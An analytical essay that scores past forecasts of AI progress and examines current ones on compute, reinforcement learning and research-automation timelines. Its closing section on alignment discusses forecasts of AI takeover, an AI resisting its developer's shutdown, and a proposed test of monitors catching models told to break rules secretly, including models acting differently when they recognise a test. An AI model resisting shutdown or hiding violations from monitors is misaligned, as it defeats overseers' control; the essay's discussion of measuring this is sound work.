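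Critics who pointed to a missing ability often described deep learning accurately, but none of their six forecasts reached the right conclusion. They argued that because networks could not do something yet, networks of that kind would not do it later. That conclusion requires a reason why neither new data nor a changed design could supply the ability. Chollet gave a reason, but it ruled out too much. Marcus had good evidence that networks failed outside their training examples, but much less that this would stop them from becoming far more useful.

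The analogy with past AI winters was weak even as a statistical argument. There were two winters in the roughly sixty years before 2018, or one every thirty years. If winters began at random at that rate, the chance of one starting within five years would be 1 − e^(−5/30), about 15%. That is high enough to justify preparing for a winter, but too low to support the claim that one was "well on its way".

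Piekniewski and Gwern took opposite sides in the debate, but both underestimated future investment because they relied on the mood they observed. Piekniewski misread that mood, and Gwern read it correctly shortly before it changed.

Sutton's general argument led to a correct conclusion, but one forecast is too little to judge a method by, and his didn't specify which systems would succeed or when. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, found that people who applied a few big ideas to every subject did poorly whether or not the ideas were correct. Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential growth in almost everything, was right on 7% of the predictions in the list Luu checked. The better forecasters in Luu's comparison knew their subject in depth and had learned from earlier mistakes.

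### Three possible lessons

One possible lesson is that a limit on one input does not determine the output when other inputs can replace it. If companies had frozen their training budgets in 2020, effective compute would still have grown about 4.5-fold a year, because computing became about 1.5 times cheaper and methods about three times more efficient each year. With rising budgets, it grew about 12.6-fold a year (4.2 from compute × 3 from methods). On a logarithmic scale, the frozen budget would have allowed about 60% of the actual pace. The true figure is probably lower, because better methods depend partly on compute.

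The lesson holds up, provided that a substitute exists. The success of language models did not remove whatever was holding back robot hands.

A second lesson is that flattening scores on one test are weak evidence about new tasks. The later history of programming and mathematics strongly supports this, but the scored forecasts barely test it. Four of them began with test scores that were flattening or becoming more expensive to improve. Constantin's forecast and Thompson and colleagues' forecast about error targets were too vague to test, Chollet's had no conclusion, and Piekniewski's, the only one that could have failed, did fail.

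Forecasters also tend to expect flattening before it arrives. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects examples. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the next model departed from their predicted path. These cases were chosen because the forecasters were wrong. The post also describes the airspeed record, which did stop rising, at about 3,500 km/h.

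The third lesson, that forecasts of capability do better than forecasts of deployment, is less secure. The table gives it some support, since six of the seven scorable forecasts about jobs, adoption or funding were wrong and the other, Ng's, was only partly right. But forecasts of capability also failed when they were based on something systems couldn't yet do, and forecasters of adoption had almost no measured trends to extend.

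Results from two larger sets of forecasts are mixed. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this could be due to chance. Prieto doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI. For example, the questions about computing power were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

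Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* uses forecasts of scores and social effects that 421 people made a year ahead. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the median forecast was off. Percentages are converted to odds first, so a score of 80% counts as 4 to 1.

| Target for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Missed by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
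| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 |

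On this scale, the revenue error is about the same size as the error for OSWorld and smaller than the one for Cybench, although Epoch AI found it the most striking result of the survey. Musk and Hinton expected deployment too soon, while the forecasters of 2025 expected too little revenue. Deployment may be harder to forecast, but it isn't reliably slower than people expect.

### How much one history can prove

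Bayes' rule shows how far an outcome should change anyone's trust in a method. Suppose one method gave continued progress a probability of 80% and another gave it 30%. When progress continues, the odds between the two methods change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.3) ≈ old odds × 2.7

Someone who began with even odds should now put 73% on the first method, while someone who began at 4 to 1 against it should put only 40% on it. The shift also depends on what the forecasters believed. If "may well be approaching a wall" meant a 60% chance of continued progress, the factor falls to 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3.

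Ten independent shifts of 2.7 would multiply the odds by about 18,000. Ten people who repeat one argument about one outcome supply nothing like that. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where n equally good estimates all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the equivalent number is

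n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.8 carry as much information as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent estimates. Ten such forecasters would therefore move the odds by a factor of roughly 3.3. An unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.8, or 1.25, independent estimates.

The forecasts in the audit depended on one another in this way. Marcus cited Hinton and Chollet as signs of a coming wall, and Garfinkel cited Carey on the limits to growth in compute. The outcomes were even more closely linked, because the success of large language models refuted eleven of the fourteen wrong conclusions, all but OpenAI's, Musk's and Hinton's. If language models had stalled after GPT-2, many of those eleven would have been scored as correct.

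### Luck

Optimists may have been right partly because AI revenue grew unusually fast. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant quotes an analysis of fast-growing software companies in which growth rates typically fell by a third to a half each time revenue doubled. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue doubled more than five times between early 2024 and August 2026. Under the usual pattern, their growth rate would have fallen to about a tenth of its starting value or less, but it rose, which nobody could have counted on in 2018.

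But training runs did not depend on that luck at first. GPT-4's final run cost at most about $110 million, under 1% of the $20 billion that Carey thought a private company could spend, and OpenAI trained it before ChatGPT had earned any money. Slower revenue would probably have held back the enormous spending on data centres after 2023, but it would not have made the forecasts of Piekniewski and Garfinkel correct, since their deadlines fell in May 2023 and February 2024.

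The other piece of luck was how quickly methods became more efficient. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Bio Anchors, which estimated how much compute human-level AI might need and when companies could supply it. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well but expected methods to improve by only about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of how the compute needed to match AlexNet fell over time, had assumed slower progress than the study found, and had said this was the least researched part of the forecast. It is too early to score the forecast's central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, but according to the post it now looks about twenty years late.

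The same post estimates that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6 times as much compute and methods three times as efficient. (The 3.6 comes from a slightly different calculation than the 4.2 used above.) Over five years, that multiplies effective compute by about 140,000. If efficiency had instead improved at Cotra's 30% a year, the factor would have been about 2,200, or roughly two-thirds as many tenfold increases. Progress would have been considerably slower, but it would not have appeared to stop.

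### A sample of memorable remarks

People remember bold statements, which are often wrong. Of the 30 conclusions that could be scored, 9 were right, and the overall score is 42% if partly right ones count as half. By the same measure, the State of AI Report scored 57% on its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its forecasts look only a year ahead and are self-graded, which favors the report in this comparison. Longer-range forecasts have done worse. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 technologies that two futurists had called very likely in 1967, and a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

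A biased sample can still be useful for comparing methods if the bias affects them about equally, but this sample is small. Arguments from curves were right in 3 of 6 cases, while arguments from missing abilities, AI winters and mood were right in none of 8. Randomly assigning the 14 verdicts would put all three right ones among the curves about 5.5% of the time. Even that figure makes the evidence for curves look stronger than it is, because it treats the verdicts as independent and ignores how much judgement went into sorting the arguments.

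### Whether the next barrier resembles the last

Researchers heard for decades that neural networks could not do certain things, and they repeatedly proved the sceptics wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* that this history makes researchers dismiss new warnings too easily. The earlier barriers were technical, such as a shortage of data and computing power, while many of the remaining ones are partly social. For example, complex models hardly beat simple regression at predicting who will commit a crime or do well in a job. In a study of car financing, data scientists struggled even to define what their model should predict.

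Their logic is sound, since past successes are evidence about the next barrier only to the extent that it resembles the earlier barriers. The forecasts about radiologists and driverless cars failed largely for the reasons they give. They were less convincing when they limited Sutton's argument to "highly circumscribed" tasks and counted language processing among them. A reader objected at the time that language as a whole is nothing like chess or Go, and language became the field where scaling brought the most progress. None of the forecasts in the audit concerned crime or job performance, so it did not test that part of their argument. Levermore had a similar doubt after scoring the 2016 survey, having found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades.

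## How to weigh today's forecasts about AI progress and risk

Many forecasts from 2025 and 2026 rely on the same kinds of argument as those from 2015 to 2020. Some forecasters expect compute to become unaffordable, some see poor returns to a particular method, and others expect progress in one field to spread to the next. Their deadlines are mostly years away, but a reader can already check how well each conclusion follows from its evidence:

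1. Separate the premise from the conclusion. In the audit, a true premise often came with a wrong conclusion.
2. Ask which returns the forecaster means: loss, benchmark scores, usefulness per dollar or progress towards general intelligence.
3. Ask what could replace the limited input, and how quickly.
4. Look for a date and a measure, and ask whether the measure will still work on that date.
5. Give more weight to forecasters with better records, but only a little more.

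Replacement can be very fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

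A test can become too imprecise to score a forecast before the forecast comes due. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors forecast, predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was a task that takes a human 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By March a newer model had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But METR's tests contained so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range for December. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that these capabilities were also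 getting harder to measure.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The best evidence on how much a track record should count comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of those 38 concerned AI performance.

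| Question | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave to it |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

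Both groups underestimated AI progress, but they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

The experts did better on AI, giving the four actual results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Better language models drove all four results, so I count them as fewer than four independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the earlier formula for dependent sources gives about 1.2, which favours the experts by a factor of roughly 3.4. If the results were independent, the factor would be about 65. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so even the smaller advantage may not carry over to topics such as regulation or investment.

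Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well because many questions were about quantities that changed slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the rule. A reader should therefore start from a measured trend, where one exists, and the median of several people's forecasts before giving extra weight to any one forecaster.

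### The argument that compute growth will slow after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from 2025, brings the old budget argument up to date. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems would grow 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 3.55-fold a year. The 2026 system would cost $22–28 billion to build. At the same pace, a system in 2028 would cost about $140 billion and one in 2030 about $770 billion, which the author thinks nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as it gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028 compute would have grown 2,000-fold, and repeating that would take

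ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050.

Text might run out at about the same time. Models that use only part of the network for each word need less compute for the same result but more text. The essay estimates that the best such model for a 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest training sets that developers had disclosed contained about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat a text about five times with little loss, but after that each repetition helps less. Even with 100 trillion good tokens, they would have to repeat the text 14 times to reach 1,400 trillion.

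A third limit is the length of a training run. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If a run lasts L years, it has to use the chips and methods available L years before that date. When these improve at a continuous rate g, the result of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless companies used more chips or spread a run over several data centres.

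The cost premise depends on revenue, which has grown quickly since the essay appeared. The big cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would use about a third of the compute coming online that year. If their capacity also took a third of the money, it would cost about $230 billion, so a $140 billion system in 2028 looks affordable. A $770 billion system would still cost more than the cloud companies' entire investment in 2026. The slowdown may come later than the essay's dates, but budgets cannot keep growing at that pace for long.

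If budgets stopped growing but methods kept improving as fast as before, effective compute would still grow at about 60% of its old pace, as in the earlier calculation for budgets frozen in 2020. But one commenter on the essay guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, methods would improve only half as fast after two or three years. Effective compute would then grow at about 37% of its old pace. The same commenter expected the slowdown to become obvious only in 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn to use the compute they already have.

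Another objection was that chip makers' profit margins would shrink once demand stopped growing, which would make computing cheaper. The essay's reply was that eliminating those margins might save 60% of a system's cost, which is worth less than three years of the 22.

There is already some evidence that a pause in the largest runs does not stop progress. The essay's forecast was that the 2026 system would be able to train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP. In September 2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4's, which used an eighth of that, yet AI had become far more capable since Grok 4. But companies were still buying much more compute for experiments and for answering users, so this was a milder test than the one the essay describes.

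Someone who forecasts that growth in training compute will slow could make the forecast scorable by predicting that the compute used in the largest known training run will grow less than twofold a year between 2029 and 2032. A forecast that AI progress will slow would need its own measure, which the forecaster should name before compute growth slows.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

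In November 2025, Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared the two ways reasoning models use extra compute, drawing on OpenAI's chart of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

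Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Two earlier studies, one of which used board games, suggested that 100 times as much pre-training is worth about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, so:

100 × pre-training ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × reinforcement learning

A hundredfold increase in pre-training is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

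Companies could ignore this poor return while they used little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training compute, but if the two start equal, it raises the total from 2 to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that other companies were close. He forecast that reinforcement learning could grow another 10 to 100 times before scaling it stopped being cheap, and that most later gains from this approach would need far more reasoning for each answer.

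The premise is plausible, but the evidence for the exact numbers is thin. The training curves come from one company and one contest. Ord also found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its scores on two other tests. That fits the theory if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, but OpenAI had not published that figure. The exchange rate also doesn't hold for some tasks, because Ord notes that scores sometimes level off below 80% however long a model reasons, and no amount of inference compute can then replace better training.

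*Slowdown After 2028* raises the related doubt that reinforcement learning may mostly teach a model to find answers it could already produce. In a study it cites, trained models did better when they had only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This can happen if, for example, a trained model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while the original has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. After 69 attempts, the original will have solved more than half of them, because 1 − 0.99^69 is just over 50%. AI's later results in research mathematics make such a tight limit on what reinforcement learning can add unlikely in that field, at least with current training methods.

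The price of a completed task later stopped falling in Zhu's data, as Ord's argument implies it would. But METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with the research. If that is right, better methods are replacing some of the compute that Ord expected companies to run short of.

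METR's estimate is uncertain too. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

Ord's forecast has no date. A good test would compare the scores of successive models at a fixed number of tokens per answer. If cheap scaling of reinforcement learning has ended and nothing has replaced it, those scores should stop rising, even while models that reason for longer keep improving.

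### Dates for automating AI research

The dates people now give for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are forecasting different things. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel until recently expected superintelligence to take the better part of a decade, but now expects it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an even shorter timescale from Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The latest dates come from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's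 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Source | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028, with no probability |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
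| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Panel of experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
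| Panel of superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and the goal's wording has changed. In autumn 2025 the company aimed for a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects, according to The Decoder. The 2026 wording describes a system that works under human supervision. A system could meet the 2026 description and fail the 2025 one, so anyone who wants to score the goal has to choose a version now. OpenAI says it met an earlier goal of building a "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

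Patel mainly argues that AI's progress in mathematics is a preview of its progress in AI research. In about two years, AI went from failing at school competitions to solving famous open problems, though this progress was mostly on questions with a clear answer. Patel grants that mathematicians also need new concepts and good questions, which AI has rarely supplied, but argues that AI companies depend on these less. This is because the companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and they can find out by trying it.

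This inference goes from one field to another, as Piekniewski's did when he predicted an AI winter from image recognition. It is stronger because Patel gives a reason why the two fields are alike, and METR's findings at Anthropic offer some direct evidence. But other evidence suggests that the likeness has limits. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, since current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

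Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far better methods can substitute for compute. Both consider a world in which the supply of chips is roughly fixed and AI systems improve their own methods. Kokotajlo thinks this would more likely than not speed up progress a great deal. Erdil doubts that the evidence is strong enough to expect better methods to replace that much compute over the next three years. Erdil also made two checkable forecasts for 2027, that AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and that it will control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had given AI an even chance of folding laundry by 2022.

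The panel's dates are conditional, so they need adjusting before anyone compares them with the others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and a median year of 2050 if that happened. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between the experts' 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

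The target is also demanding, because the AI has to outperform those professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a human. Such an AI could arrive decades after automated AI research without contradicting OpenAI's goal, but Patel's forecast for 2030 clearly conflicts with the panel's.

The panel's short-term forecasts quickly became outdated. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to expect software progress sooner than the panel did, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will outperform professionals in every occupation.

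### Combining two forecasts of the same event

Erdil and Kokotajlo did give probabilities for one and the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Taking 60% for Kokotajlo, a weighted average is

combined probability = w × 60% + (1 − w) × 20%

where w is the weight on Kokotajlo.

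| Weight on Kokotajlo | Weight on Erdil | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 44% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% |

Weights of 60% and 40% mean trusting one forecaster 1.5 times as much as the other. That is a reasonable adjustment for a somewhat better record, since a single outcome shifted the odds by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. The adjustment changes the answer by only four percentage points, and even a three-to-one weighting in favour of Kokotajlo would raise it only to 50%.

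The average also depends on the number chosen for "more than 50%". If Kokotajlo meant 70%, the average with equal weights rises from 40% to 45%, a bigger change than the track record makes. Asking a forecaster for an exact probability can therefore be more useful than arguing at length about whose past predictions were better.

Many decisions don't depend on these adjustments. A government that would prepare for superintelligence at a 10% chance should prepare under every weighting, even one that counts only Erdil's forecast. In the discussion, both men agreed that society needed a workable plan in either case. The weights matter more when the combined probability is near the threshold for a decision, for example if a pause in development seemed worthwhile only above 40%.

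### Forecasts about alignment

People who correctly predicted that larger models would be more capable have earned some trust on that subject, but not on alignment, which means getting AI systems to follow human intentions. A scaling law predicts loss, and a system can predict text or solve problems very well while pursuing the wrong goal. For the same reason, Marcus's mistaken forecast that deep learning would hit a wall does not discredit his warnings about unreliable systems. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI.

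Automated research could help with alignment, but Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt it would advance as quickly as AI's other abilities. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace.

Kokotajlo has forecast that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years and misaligned systems will be in charge. This could be scored, with a deadline of November 2028 if "a couple of years" is counted from November 2026, but Kokotajlo would still need to say what counts as a substantial slowdown and what counts as losing control. One possible early sign is an AI system that keeps running for a month despite its developer's efforts to shut it down. That would support only part of the forecast, because it falls far short of AI being in charge. If companies did slow down substantially, the forecast would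 be void and shouldn't be counted as wrong.

A second forecast could come from OpenAI's warning that more capable systems "can become harder to monitor". The warning describes only a possibility, but anyone could turn it into a prediction that monitors will catch a smaller share of hidden violations by the end of 2027 than they do now. Testers would run 1,000 trials on each new model, instructing it to break a rule secretly and counting how often a monitor caught it, with the false alarm rate held fixed. If monitors caught 95% of violations at first, the sampling error would be about 0.7 percentage points, so a fall to 92% would probably not be due to chance. The harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it is instructed to hide something than when it does so without being told to, and differently again if it recognises the test.
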